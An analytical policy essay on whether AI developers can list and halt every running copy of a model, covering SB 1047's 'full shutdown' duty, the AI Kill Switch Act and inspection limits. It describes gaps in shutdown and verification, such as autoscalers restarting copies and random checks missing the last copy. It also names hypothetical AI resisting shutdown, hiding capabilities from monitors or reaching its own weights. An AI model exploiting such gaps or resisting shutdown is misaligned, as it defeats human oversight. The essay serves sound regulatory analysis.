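# Full shutdown of every running copy as a test of permitted AI replication

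## What it means to be able to halt every copy

Companies that build large AI models run many copies of each model at once, starting more when demand rises and shutting some down when it falls. A law against AI replication therefore has to specify which copying it forbids. One possible rule, called the shutdown test here, permits copying only if the developer can list and halt every copy within a stated scope.

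The idea comes from SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown", which meant stopping a model's training and the operation of all copies they control. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* lists this duty, along with cybersecurity and a written safety plan, among the things a developer must have in place before and during training. The shutdown test extends the bill's logic to define permitted replication, which the bill itself did not do. If a developer may not train a model it cannot stop, then perhaps nobody should copy a model beyond the point where the developer can stop it. Whether the extension works depends heavily on what "every copy" means, and understanding that takes some knowledge of how models run.

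### From one file to thousands of running copies

A trained model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, stored in a file. The file does nothing until an operator loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), and starts a program that takes in text, does arithmetic with the weights and returns more text. The file on a disk is a stored copy, while the weights in the chips' memory are a running copy when the program is using them to answer requests. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can start a running copy from a stored one.

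The hardware needed to run one copy of a model varies widely. A small version of DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion parameters, runs on a personal computer. GLM 5.1 has 744 billion parameters, and its weights take up 756 gigabytes, according to *How to Build an Inference Platform*, the company Intility's account of its own system. *Beyond Release* (2025), a study of access to AI models, gives a rule of thumb that running a model takes about 20% more memory than the weights alone. One copy of GLM 5.1 would therefore need at least twelve of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory and cost roughly $25,000 each.

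One running copy can handle many requests at the same time, but only up to a point, after which everyone waits. So operators load the same weights again on further chips and put a router in front to share out the traffic. Software known as an autoscaler then adjusts the number of copies. The operators of a small service described in *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026) let theirs range between one and eight copies, aiming at four simultaneous requests for each. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, does the same thing on a much larger scale. Its two main models together occupied 278 machines of eight chips each at the busiest point of one day in February 2025, and 226.75 on average, because the company moved machines to research and training at night. (The figures come from Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, a hosting company's repost of DeepSeek's own note.)

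A model's copies may run in several companies' data centres and on several kinds of chip. Anthropic offers its Claude models through its own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, and runs them on three families of chips, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Amazon and Google act as cloud partners, which means they serve another company's model to customers from their own data centres. Other firms run platforms that host models for anyone. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) covers a year of traffic on one such platform, which handled 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users across 9,174 models. The platform offered some of these models, and users added the others.

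### Why the number of copies depends on the unit

If a regulator asks a developer how many copies of its model exist, an engineer could honestly give at least three very different answers.

She could count files, but their number depends on decisions about storage and reliability and has no fixed relation to the number of running copies. Intility keeps its weights on shared network storage because a separate file for every model on every machine would take up too much space. It also wants enough stored copies on enough machines that a running copy can start quickly and survive the loss of a machine. Thousands of running copies can be loaded from a single file, and a forgotten backup adds to the file count without adding a running copy until someone loads it.

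The number of running copies is less definite than it sounds. SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a single deployment of DeepSeek's model on 12 machines with 8 chips each, or 96 chips in total, but the number of copies is neither 12 nor 96. Even calling it one copy is debatable, because one group of machines reads the user's prompt and another writes the answer, and both groups need the weights.

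Or she could count the agents and conversations. An agent is a model working through a task with tools over many steps, and it need not be tied to one piece of hardware. One chip can process several conversations in parallel, and successive steps of one conversation can run in New York, then Texas, then California. Philosophers have examined this while asking where, if anywhere, a language model's mind would be. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) distinguish the physical instance (hardware running the model) from the virtual instance (the model as it takes part in one conversation). Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users are talking to something tied to the conversation thread, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware.

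The same difficulty arises in liability law. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask which AI did the damage when a swarm of agents breaks the law. They cite Kimi K2.5, a model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents on one task. Those sub-agents might share one running copy or be spread over many.

Different ways of counting copies can give answers that differ by a factor of hundreds. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, a rough calculation published in October 2025 by the research organisation Epoch AI, counts workers by the amount of work done. It estimates that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and divides that by the number of tokens a day of human work would take. At the pace of human thought, about 240,000 tokens a day, this gives about 80 million workers. At the rate GPT-5 itself uses tokens on software tasks, it gives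 between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch settled on 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, and called the calculation speculative. It also assumed that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips for running models. If each running copy needed 12 chips, those chips could run 40,000 copies; if each needed 96, they could run 5,000. These two figures are only illustrations, because Epoch could only estimate GPT-5's size, but they show how thousands of copies could count as millions of digital workers.

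The running copy is the sensible unit for a rule about halting because it is what an operator can stop. Ending one conversation leaves the copy free to serve the next, and stopping only one copy may just move the conversation to another machine. Stopping every copy also stops every agent that depends on the model, though an agent whose software can call another company's model may continue with that one.

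### Scope, enumeration, halting and verification

The shutdown test has four parts, and a developer can pass some of them while failing others.

A shutdown rule has to specify which copies count. A narrow rule covers only copies in the developer's custody, on hardware it owns or rents. A wider one covers every copy under the developer's control, meaning every copy it has the practical or legal power to stop, whoever owns the hardware. The widest covers all copies anywhere, including those that outsiders started from leaked weights. The rule also has to specify whether it covers stored copies and derivatives, such as models that customers have fine-tuned or built into other software. Stored copies aren't running, so the equivalent of being able to halt them is being able to prevent anyone from starting them.

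Enumeration means listing every running copy. This is harder than it looks even on a developer's own servers, as work on autoscalers, the software that adds and removes copies as demand changes, has shown. The prototype in *Cross-Model Autoscaling for Shared LLM Serving* (2026) takes its count of copies from the software that manages the service, because performance readings alone do not reveal whether a copy is starting, serving or shutting down. The controller in *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) tracks how many copies it last ordered and how many are ready, but the second number includes only copies whose readings it managed to collect. Readings may also be out of date by the time they arrive, and *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a review of the field, lists this delay among the main unsolved problems of autoscaling. A company with decent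 records can still list its own copies at a given moment, but the list is accurate only for that moment, and including copies on machines run by others depends on the records those operators keep.

The systems that keep a service reliable can make it harder to halt, because they replace copies that disappear. Intility, like any operator, wants its running copies to survive a machine going down. If a developer in an emergency only cuts the power to some servers, these systems may start replacements elsewhere, so a stop order has to reach the autoscaler as well as the copies.

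Someone then has to check that the copies have stopped. A count of zero on the developer's screen is weak evidence if it leaves out copies that have lost contact with the monitoring software, because those look the same as copies that have stopped. The developer would also need confirmation from each cloud platform, since the same change can reach them on different dates. When Anthropic fixed a routing fault in September 2025, it began deploying the fix on September 4, finished on its own platform and on Vertex AI by September 16, and finished on Bedrock by September 18. An emergency stop would presumably go much faster, since engineers have good reason to roll out a repair cautiously.

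### Cutting off users, stopping computation, deleting weights

People use "shut down" to mean different things when they talk about a company's model. In the mildest sense, users can no longer reach the model. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for handling incidents with advanced models, recommends that developers be able to quickly restrict access for some or all users, or to some or all functions, and treats emergency shutdown as a separate case. Cutting off customers leaves the weights in the chips' memory. It may also leave the developer's own agents running, since they don't need a customer account.

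Stopping computation goes further, because the operator ends the program and the chips do no more work for the model. An intermediate state is easy to confuse with this one. *ePACT* (2026) describes a way of controlling the energy use of AI servers in which a deactivated copy accepts no new requests but finishes those it has begun. Its weights remain in the chips' memory so that it can return to service without reloading them. Such a copy would seem switched off to a new user even while it was still processing earlier requests.

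Of these steps, only deleting the weights prevents a restart, and only if every stored copy is deleted. Developers have reasons to keep the weights. Anthropic has committed to preserving those of its models, as Arbel and colleagues note, partly out of concern that models might act to avoid being shut down. Such a company could therefore restart a model it has retired.

The shutdown test requires the second of these powers, the ability to stop computation. SB 1047 required the same, defining full shutdown as a "cessation of operation". This seems the right condition to place on copying. Cutting off users is not enough, because a copy with no users can still be running an agent. Requiring deletion at every alarm would be excessive, since many alarms will be false and a developer that had to destroy its model to stop it would hesitate to stop it. Because the files remain after a shutdown, the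 developer must also guard them.

### An invented inventory of 10,000 copies

In a hypothetical example, a developer's model has 10,000 running copies in four kinds of place. The developer's contracts let it order its cloud partners to stop their copies, but it has no such power over one customer, which runs the model on a network with no outside connection.

| Where the copies run | Running copies | Can the developer list them? | Can the developer halt them? |
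|---|---|---|---|
| Servers it owns or rents | 7,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud partners' servers | 2,500 | Yes, from the partners' records | Yes, if the partners obey |
| A customer's isolated network | 100 | Yes, from the customer's reports | No |
| Machines running leaked weights | 400 | No, it can only estimate | No |

If only copies in custody count, the developer can halt all 7,000 and passes. If every running copy counts and the partners obey, it can halt 9,500 of 10,000, or 95%, and fails a test that requires halting every copy. If the partners refuse, the figure drops to 70%. If only copies that the developer authorised count, the leaked ones are excluded. The developer can then halt 9,500 of 9,600, about 99%, if the partners obey, but it still fails because of a single customer.

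Between the first result and the second, the developer became able to stop 2,500 more copies, but its score fell. The definition determines the total number of copies used to calculate the score, so a developer can get a perfect score by arguing for a narrow definition.

The developer cannot halt the two remaining groups of copies, for different reasons. It knows about the 100 copies on the isolated network, and could write into the contract a right to order a halt and some means of checking that the customer complied. A contract would not help with the 400 escaped copies, which run where neither the developer nor anyone it authorised put them. The figure of 400 is a guess, since whoever runs leaked weights has no reason to report it. If the true number were 4,000, the developer could still halt only 9,500 of 13,600 copies, about 70%, and its own records would be unchanged.

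## California's SB 1047: full shutdown of copies the developer controls

A developer's score on the shutdown test depends on which copies count. Legislators had to specify this in SB 1047, and they changed their answer several times. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, and it was amended ten times before both houses passed it at the end of August. Over those months, the shutdown duty narrowed from copies on anybody's computer, if the April wording is read literally, to copies "controlled by a developer".

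### How the definition narrowed

The April 16 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model (one large enough for the bill to apply) and all its copies and derivatives. Derivatives included modified and unmodified copies, and combinations of the model with other software. The developer had to be able to stop them on every computer and storage device within the "custody, control, or possession of a person", including machines that another company provided remotely under an agreement. A copy therefore stayed in scope even if the developer rented the server it ran on.

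The definition of full shutdown referred to "a person" without saying that this person had to be the developer, and the bill defined a person as any individual, company or other nongovernmental group. Taken literally, this required a developer to be able to stop its model on the computers of customers, of strangers who had downloaded it and of thieves. Probably nobody intended this. Wiener said the provision applied only to models in the developer's possession and promised an amendment to make that clear, according to Transformer's *Wiener*, a news report published before the amendment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that he too had always thought this was the bill's intent.

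The California Legislature's June 5 amendment replaced "a person" with the developer of the original model and anyone operating a computing cluster, meaning a large group of linked machines that can train AI. It also excluded any model available under a licence that was neither granted "on a discretionary basis" nor separately negotiated. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains this exclusion as a reply to supporters of open-source models, who worried that only a closed model could meet the duty. A developer that publishes its weights offers everyone the same licence, so the duty no longer covered copies that people run under such a licence. But the wording was clumsy, and a developer could have argued that the exclusion also covered hosted copies on its own servers, since a business that clicks through standard terms to use a hosted model has not negotiated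 anything either.

The exclusion lasted only a few weeks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for the committee's June 18 hearing on a rewritten bill, gives a new definition of full shutdown in three parts: stopping the training of a covered model, stopping a covered model, and stopping all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer". The California Legislature's July 3 text has the same wording. The new definition omits the earlier references to custody, possession, computers, storage devices and machines provided remotely.

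This version had two faults. It defined full shutdown as stopping "any of" the three things, so a developer that halted a training run but left every copy serving customers could claim to have carried out a full shutdown. It also applied the condition of control only to derivatives, not to the covered model itself. The second fault mattered less because the bill still counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the condition already covered nearly every copy. Both faults are gone from the California Legislature's August 22 text, which requires stopping "all of" the three and limits both the model and the derivatives to those that a developer controls. The enrolled bill, the final version that went to the governor, has the same wording.

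Dropping the reference to storage devices narrowed the duty more than dropping "custody" and "possession" did. A company that holds a copy on its own machines can nearly always stop it, so "controlled" probably covers most of what those two words covered. It was never clear what "cessation of operation" on a storage device meant, but the April wording at least suggested that the developer had to deal with stored copies somehow. The enrolled text requires only that operation cease, so a developer could keep every file.

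One change in June, however, widened the shutdown duty. Until then, a developer could exempt a model by determining that it had no hazardous capability, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. The committee removed this exemption, so the duty applied to every model above the size threshold.

Public argument over the bill still relied on text that these amendments had changed. On August 19, THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quoted an open letter from the AI Alliance, a group of developers and users that promotes open AI, warning that the bill would dramatically affect the open-source community. The letter described a full-shutdown duty on models trained with 10^26 operations "or similar performance", but legislators had deleted the performance criterion on June 5. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's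 AI safety bill* lists the scope of the "kill switch" among the four most significant points on which opponents misrepresented the bill. That charge is fair for the summer versions, but it would be harsh on anyone who had read the April text literally.

### What the enrolled bill required

The duty in the California Legislature's enrolled text applied only to very large models. A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning, or adjusting a trained model's weights with additional data, produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. According to the committee's analysis, the most advanced models of June 2024 were at roughly a tenth of the main threshold, so the bill was aimed at models that did not yet exist. From 2027 a state agency could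 have changed the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would have been adjusted only for inflation.

The definition of a derivative appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers unmodified copies, copies with changes other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. In the enrolled text, it covers fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The July text had no cost condition. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, $10 million buys about 10^25 operations, so a fine-tuned copy would count as a derivative only if its fine-tuning took between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations. Nearly all fine-tuning is far smaller than that. According to the committee's analysis, which relies on a figure from OpenAI, a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples.

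Under a literal reading of the bill, then, a customer's cheaply fine-tuned copy was not a derivative, and the developer did not need to be able to stop it, even on the developer's own servers. A court might well have rejected that reading. Almost any copy in use works with other software, which would make it a derivative under another part of the definition, and the bill required courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* simply calls a derivative a copy or modified version of a covered model, which shows that the bill's supporters thought the definition included fine-tuned copies like this one.

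The bill required a developer to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training. No copies exist at that point, so the developer would have needed a working method for stopping the training run and any copies it later controlled. The bill did not define "promptly" or prescribe a method. It also did not tie the duty to the number of copies, so a developer could have gone from 100 running copies to 10,000 without asking permission or demonstrating that its stop order still reached them all. The developer would have had to re-evaluate its procedures and safeguards every year and, from January 2026, hire an outside auditor annually to check its compliance.

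The bill also did not require a list of copies, which is the other half of the shutdown test. Its nearest equivalent was a duty to take reasonable care that the actions of a model and its derivatives could be traced back to the model or derivative responsible. This would help investigators after an attack, but it would not tell the developer how many copies were running at a given time. An auditor could have argued that the bill implied a list, because a developer can't reliably stop copies it doesn't know about, but would have found no support for that argument in the text.

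The bill let the developer decide when it would carry out a full shutdown. Before training, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol that described in detail the conditions for one. It then had to publish a redacted copy and keep the full one for as long as the model was available plus five years. Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024), a law firm's account of the vetoed bill, lists these conditions as a required part of the protocol. The June 5 text had asked for the conditions that "would require the execution of" a full shutdown, which sounds more like an obligation. The later wording still imposed some obligation, because the developer had to implement the protocol as written. If a company published the condition "we will shut down if a model tries to copy itself to outside servers" and then did nothing when that happened, it would have broken its protocol and therefore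 the law. But it could have chosen conditions so extreme that they would hardly ever arise, and redacted them if publication endangered public safety or revealed trade secrets.

By August the bill also required a developer enacting a full shutdown to take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It defined this as systems whose loss would seriously weaken security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. If a hospital network relied on one copy of a model, the clause seems to permit the developer to leave that copy running and stop the rest, since it mentions the risk from shutting down "particular covered model derivatives". On this reading, the developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown but could choose a partial one in an emergency.

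A developer that had never built an off switch would not necessarily have paid a penalty. The Attorney General could seek a civil penalty only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for a later one it was 30%. Those maximums came to at least $10 million and $30 million for any model above the $100 million threshold. Without such harm or threat, the bill relied on auditors' reports, an annual compliance statement signed by a senior executive, employees who were free to go to the Attorney General, and the possibility of an injunction.

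Courts also lost their explicit power to order a full shutdown or the deletion of the model and its weights. The June version allowed either order when there was harm or an imminent threat, but amendments that Wiener announced on August 15 dropped both as named remedies, as Nathan Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and he presents the change as bringing the bill closer to ordinary California law, under which a court grants an injunction only against acts that threaten irreparable injury.

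The enrolled bill's requirements also did not apply to a product or service to the extent that they "strictly conflict" with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body. If a federal agency's contract prohibited the developer from having any means of switching off the agency's copies, the shutdown duty would not have covered those copies. It would still have covered the same model's commercial copies, because the bill expressly provided that federal use of a model did not exempt its other uses.

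### Four copies and the word "controlled"

The bill does not define "controlled". If the word means "able to stop", which is its most natural definition, every developer meets the duty automatically, because it only has to be able to stop the copies it is able to stop. For the duty to require anything, control has to depend on something else, such as running the hardware, holding the account through which the copy runs, or having a contractual right to give orders about it. A company with the legal right to stop a copy would then have to build the means to do so quickly.

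Whether a full shutdown covers a copy can depend on the version of the bill and on the word "controlled", as four examples show. The first copy runs on servers the developer rents. The second runs on a cloud partner's own machines. The third was fine-tuned by a customer and runs on that customer's computers. The fourth has been stolen.

| Copy | April 16 text, read literally | June 5 text | Enrolled text |
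|---|---|---|---|
| On rented servers | Included | Included | Included |
| At a cloud partner | Included | Included if the partner's machines count as a computing cluster | Included if the developer controls it |
| Fine-tuned and run by a customer | Included | Excluded, unless the developer keeps control or the customer runs a computing cluster | Excluded, unless the developer keeps control |
| Stolen | Included | Excluded, unless it runs on someone's computing cluster | Excluded |

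The copy on rented servers is easy under all three versions. The enrolled text no longer mentions machines provided remotely, but a developer that starts and stops its own program on a rented server controls that program on any sensible reading. (The company that owns the server had a separate duty under the bill to be able to shut down its customers' resources.)

Most of the practical difficulty involves copies that a cloud partner runs on its own chips. If the contract requires the partner to stop the model within an hour of the developer's request, the developer could reasonably be said to control the copy, because it has a legal power to stop it, even though the partner's engineers would do the work. If the contract has no term about stopping the model, the developer can only ask the partner to stop it in an emergency. A lawyer for the developer would then argue that the developer does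 not control this copy, so the shutdown duty does not apply to it.

This discourages developers from negotiating for the right to stop their partners' copies, because a developer that has the right must be able to exercise it promptly. The bill did void contract terms that shifted liability for a violation onto someone else in exchange for access to a developer's products, and it let courts disregard corporate structures that affiliated companies had set up to avoid liability unreasonably. Neither provision clearly covers two independent companies whose contract doesn't mention shutdown. The April wording avoided this problem because it included the partner's machines regardless of the contract's terms.

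Whether the developer must be able to shut down the customer's fine-tuned copy depends on where it runs and how much the customer spent. If the customer had fine-tuned it through the developer's service, the copy would run on the developer's servers under the developer's control, and the only doubt would be whether a cheap fine-tuned copy counts as a derivative. If the copy runs on the customer's own computers, it falls outside the developer's duty unless the contract or a technical lock keeps the developer in control. If the customer spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, the customer is itself a developer, with its own covered model and a duty to be able to shut that model down.

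A stolen copy is the simplest case under the enrolled text. It is a derivative because it is an unmodified copy, but the developer does not control it, so the developer's duty to be able to shut it down ends once the theft succeeds. The supporters' summary confirms this reading for a similar case, stating that the shutdown requirement does not cover copies of released weights held by others.

### What remained of the developer's duties after a theft

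Other parts of the bill did apply to theft. The bill required the developer to put in place, before training began, reasonable protections against unauthorised access, including by "advanced persistent threats", its term for attackers with great skill and resources. If someone stole the weights because the developer had neglected these protections, the developer would have violated the act. The penalty clause covered violations that cause the theft of property, so it might have applied immediately if a court accepted that weights are property.

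The developer then had to report the theft to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. The bill counted the theft, escape or inadvertent release of weights as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from an attack on infrastructure. It is less clear whether the developer had to report later uses of the stolen copy. The reporting duty covered incidents affecting the covered model or derivatives "controlled by the developer", and Foley's *California Dreamin'* (2024), a law firm's summary of an earlier version of the bill, describes the same limit. The theft itself clearly affects the model, but if the thief used the stolen copy in a cyberattack six months later, the developer could argue that the attack involved a derivative it did not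 control, and that it had nothing to report.

Some duties were not limited to copies the developer controlled. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent covered models and their derivatives, wherever they were, from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. The bill did exclude harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model had not caused or materially enabled, but the victim of a stolen model would allege careless storage. A developer could therefore be liable for harm done by a stolen copy, even though it had no duty to be able to shut that copy down. The victim would have had to show that the developer had failed to take reasonable care, so a company with good security that lost its weights to a better-equipped intelligence service would probably not have been liable.

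### The argument over copies nobody can halt

The argument for limiting the duty to copies the developer controls is strong. A thief can run a stolen model on machines with no outside connection, and a file of weights contains no switch that lets the developer shut it down. No developer can therefore promise, before training, that it will be able to stop a copy stolen later. SB 1047 made the ability to shut a model down a condition of training it, so a duty covering every copy anywhere would have been an undeclared ban on training large models. Legislators who want such a ban should propose it openly. The limit also puts the burden on guarding the weights before anyone takes them, which the developer can do.

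Critics can use the bill's own justification to argue against the limit. The committee's analysis opens with a warning from AI company employees about losing control of autonomous systems, then says developers need shutdown capabilities only for "rogue models they themselves control". That would cover some dangerous models, such as one misbehaving on the developer's own servers, but not a copy that has escaped, which is the kind a public authority would most want to be able to shut down.

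The law can also hold people responsible for a result without ordering them to do the impossible. Someone who keeps a tiger is generally liable for injuries it causes after escaping, even if he secured the cage carefully and couldn't recapture the animal. California could have kept the limit on the shutdown duty and still made developers liable for stolen copies, however careful they had been. The August amendments moved in the opposite direction by replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill.

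The impossibility argument seems right about the shutdown duty itself, since ordering a company to stop a program on a stranger's disconnected computer achieves nothing. The argument is much weaker against a rule about copying, because such a rule applies before the copy exists. A developer that cannot halt a stolen copy can still decline to send its weights to a data centre with poor security. SB 1047's shutdown duty covered the copies a developer still controlled when the time came to stop them. Apart from its general duties of security and care, the bill did not address whether the developer should have made a particular copy, or how likely the developer was to lose control of it.

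### The veto and the laws that followed

The Assembly passed the final bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate, which had approved an earlier version 32 to 1, passed it 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. According to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an entry in Kris Yotam's wiki, he objected that the bill singled out large models by their computing power, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. The legislature's deadline to override the veto passed on November 30.

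This objection concerned which models the bill covered, so it would apply to the shutdown duty however one defined control. SB 1047 would have required an off switch for a very large model writing poems but not for a small one helping to run a power station. Supporters could answer that the large model can do far more than write poems and that a developer can't know before training what people will use it for. The veto did not address the meaning of "controlled", and since the bill never became law, no court has had to interpret the term.

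In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a bill that relied mainly on disclosure. One committee amendment would have required developers only to disclose whether they could shut a model down. A developer with no off switch would have violated SB 1047 but could have complied with the amendment by admitting that it had none. Disclosure might still have been useful, because customers, insurers and regulators would have learned which companies could stop their models, and few companies would want to admit publicly that they couldn't.

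The version of SB 53 that Newsom signed in September 2025 no longer includes the disclosure requirement. It requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A company might mention a shutdown in that description, but it does not have to. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to have a written safety protocol and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, as SB 1047 would have done, but it did not require them to be able to shut their models down.

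## Government orders to stop a model: the AI Kill Switch Act and the EU's recall power

SB 1047 left the decision to shut a model down mostly to its developer. Two later measures let a government make that decision. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to stop its model. The European Union's AI Act, already law, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, ask a company to withdraw or recall a model and fine it for refusing. An official using either power needs to know which copies the order covers and whether they have stopped.

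### Who would have to be able to stop a model

The American bill applies to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. SB 1047 used the same sum but combined it with a count of arithmetic operations, which the new bill leaves out. A company has duties only if it meets three conditions at once:

- It operates such a system, or a system that incorporates one.
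- It makes the technology available to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The bill exempts anyone who operates or offers the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

A company can meet all three conditions without having developed the model. A cloud partner that earns enough from someone else's model would itself have to be able to stop it. This is an improvement on SB 1047, under which a developer could avoid responsibility for a partner's copies by never negotiating the right to stop them. But the revenue condition applies to each company separately. If ten hosting companies each earned $100 million from the same model, none of them would have to be able to stop it.

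New models may also be exempt for a while. A model released in March 2027 earned nothing in 2026, so if "such technology" means that particular model, its operator has no duties until January 2028, when a newer model may already have replaced it. If the phrase means all of a company's AI systems together, this gap disappears. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the department, would decide which companies and models the bill covers. CISA would have to revise the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after, so it could probably close both gaps without going back to Congress.

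### What the company must be able to do

CISA's rules would require a covered company to keep the technical ability to stop inference (running the model to produce answers) and to end users' access. The company would also have to be able to suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that it or the department identifies as risky, and to "shut down such technology".

The bill does not specify what shutting down involves beyond stopping inference. Courts usually assume that every item in a list adds something, so shutting down probably means more than halting the programs that answer requests. It might include ending training runs, or disabling the autoscaler so that no new copies start. It cannot include deleting the weights, because a company that receives an order must preserve them. The shutdown test does not require deleting them either.

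CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures for less serious cases. A company might slow the model down, give it fewer chips, disable one capability, or move the services that depend on it to an earlier version. Like SB 1047, the bill does not require a company to list its running copies.

### From the order to the inspection

The department could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

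- A system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

One of the bill's examples of lost control is a model that gains unauthorised access to its own weights, which it would need to copy itself. The department could therefore act on a step towards self-replication before any copy had left the company's servers. But it might hear about that step too late, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047.

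Before giving an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the bill gives the department no direct access to anyone's servers, so the company would carry out the order itself. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic readings from the machines running it), notify operators and users as far as it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied, all "as soon as practicable". The department would then have to verify compliance by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or another forensic review, and report to Congress on the incident and the order.

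Verification goes beyond anything in SB 1047 and would be difficult. Telemetry is the quickest evidence, but the company produces it, and it leaves out any copy that has lost contact with the monitoring software. Finding thousands of busy chips in a data centre would prove little, because the company is free to run other models on them, so inspectors would have to establish which weights each machine has loaded. The duty to preserve the weights helps, because inspectors could compare what they find with the preserved file. An exact comparison would still miss a slightly fine-tuned copy.

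Inspectors also can't look everywhere. Suppose a developer with 7,000 copies on its own servers reports that all have stopped, when 70 are still running. An inspector who checks 100 of the 7,000 places at random has about a 37% chance of finding none of the 70. Checking 300 places cuts that chance to about 5%. If only one copy is still running, a check of 300 places will miss it about 96% of the time, and one copy may be enough for an agent to continue its work. Random checks can catch a company that ignored the order, but they are unlikely to find the last copy. To find it, inspectors would need a complete record of which machines were running the model before the order, and the bill does not require companies to keep one. The department could subpoena documents, including cloud partners' records, but outside the United States it could investigate only as far as the applicable law allowed.

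A company could appeal an order but would have to comply with it in the meantime. It would have 48 hours after the Secretary signed the order to ask for reconsideration. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and a failure to respond would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order, so a company that lost its appeal would have to wait for the department to lift it.

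The maximum penalty is $2 million for each day of an ordinary violation, such as having no working switch, and $20 million for each day of violating the emergency provisions. The smallest companies the bill covers take in $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so either maximum penalty would exceed their daily revenue. But a company that earned $40 billion a year from its models would take in about $110 million a day, and the higher penalty would be less than a fifth of that. The department could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court for an injunction, which a company of that size would probably fear more than the penalty.

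A compliance clause weakens all of this. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a fault found in a routine drill, but the clause makes no exception for emergency orders. If the Secretary ordered a shutdown and the autoscaler kept restarting the model for four weeks, the company could argue that it had corrected a technical defect in time and so committed no violation.

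### Copies that other people hold

A developer that only publishes weights is almost certainly outside the bill. It may run the model for its own research, but a download is not much like a programming interface or a hosted service, because the developer plays no part in running the copy afterwards. Lieu told CNBC that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, because people can change them however they like after release (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Another company that hosted the same model and earned $500 million from it would have to be able to stop the copies it ran. CISA would have to consider how developers make their weights available when it revised the definitions, so it might later try to include publishers.

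The bill is less clear when a covered company's customers run the model on their own machines. "Shut down such technology" could mean stopping only the copies the company operates, or stopping the model wherever it runs. The bill never uses the word "copy", and it has no equivalent of SB 1047's limit to what a developer controls. The duty to notify every "operator or user" supports the narrower meaning, because it implies that others may operate the technology and that the company only has to inform them. But the notice must also explain how far the order might affect those operators, which makes more sense if a shutdown can include their copies.

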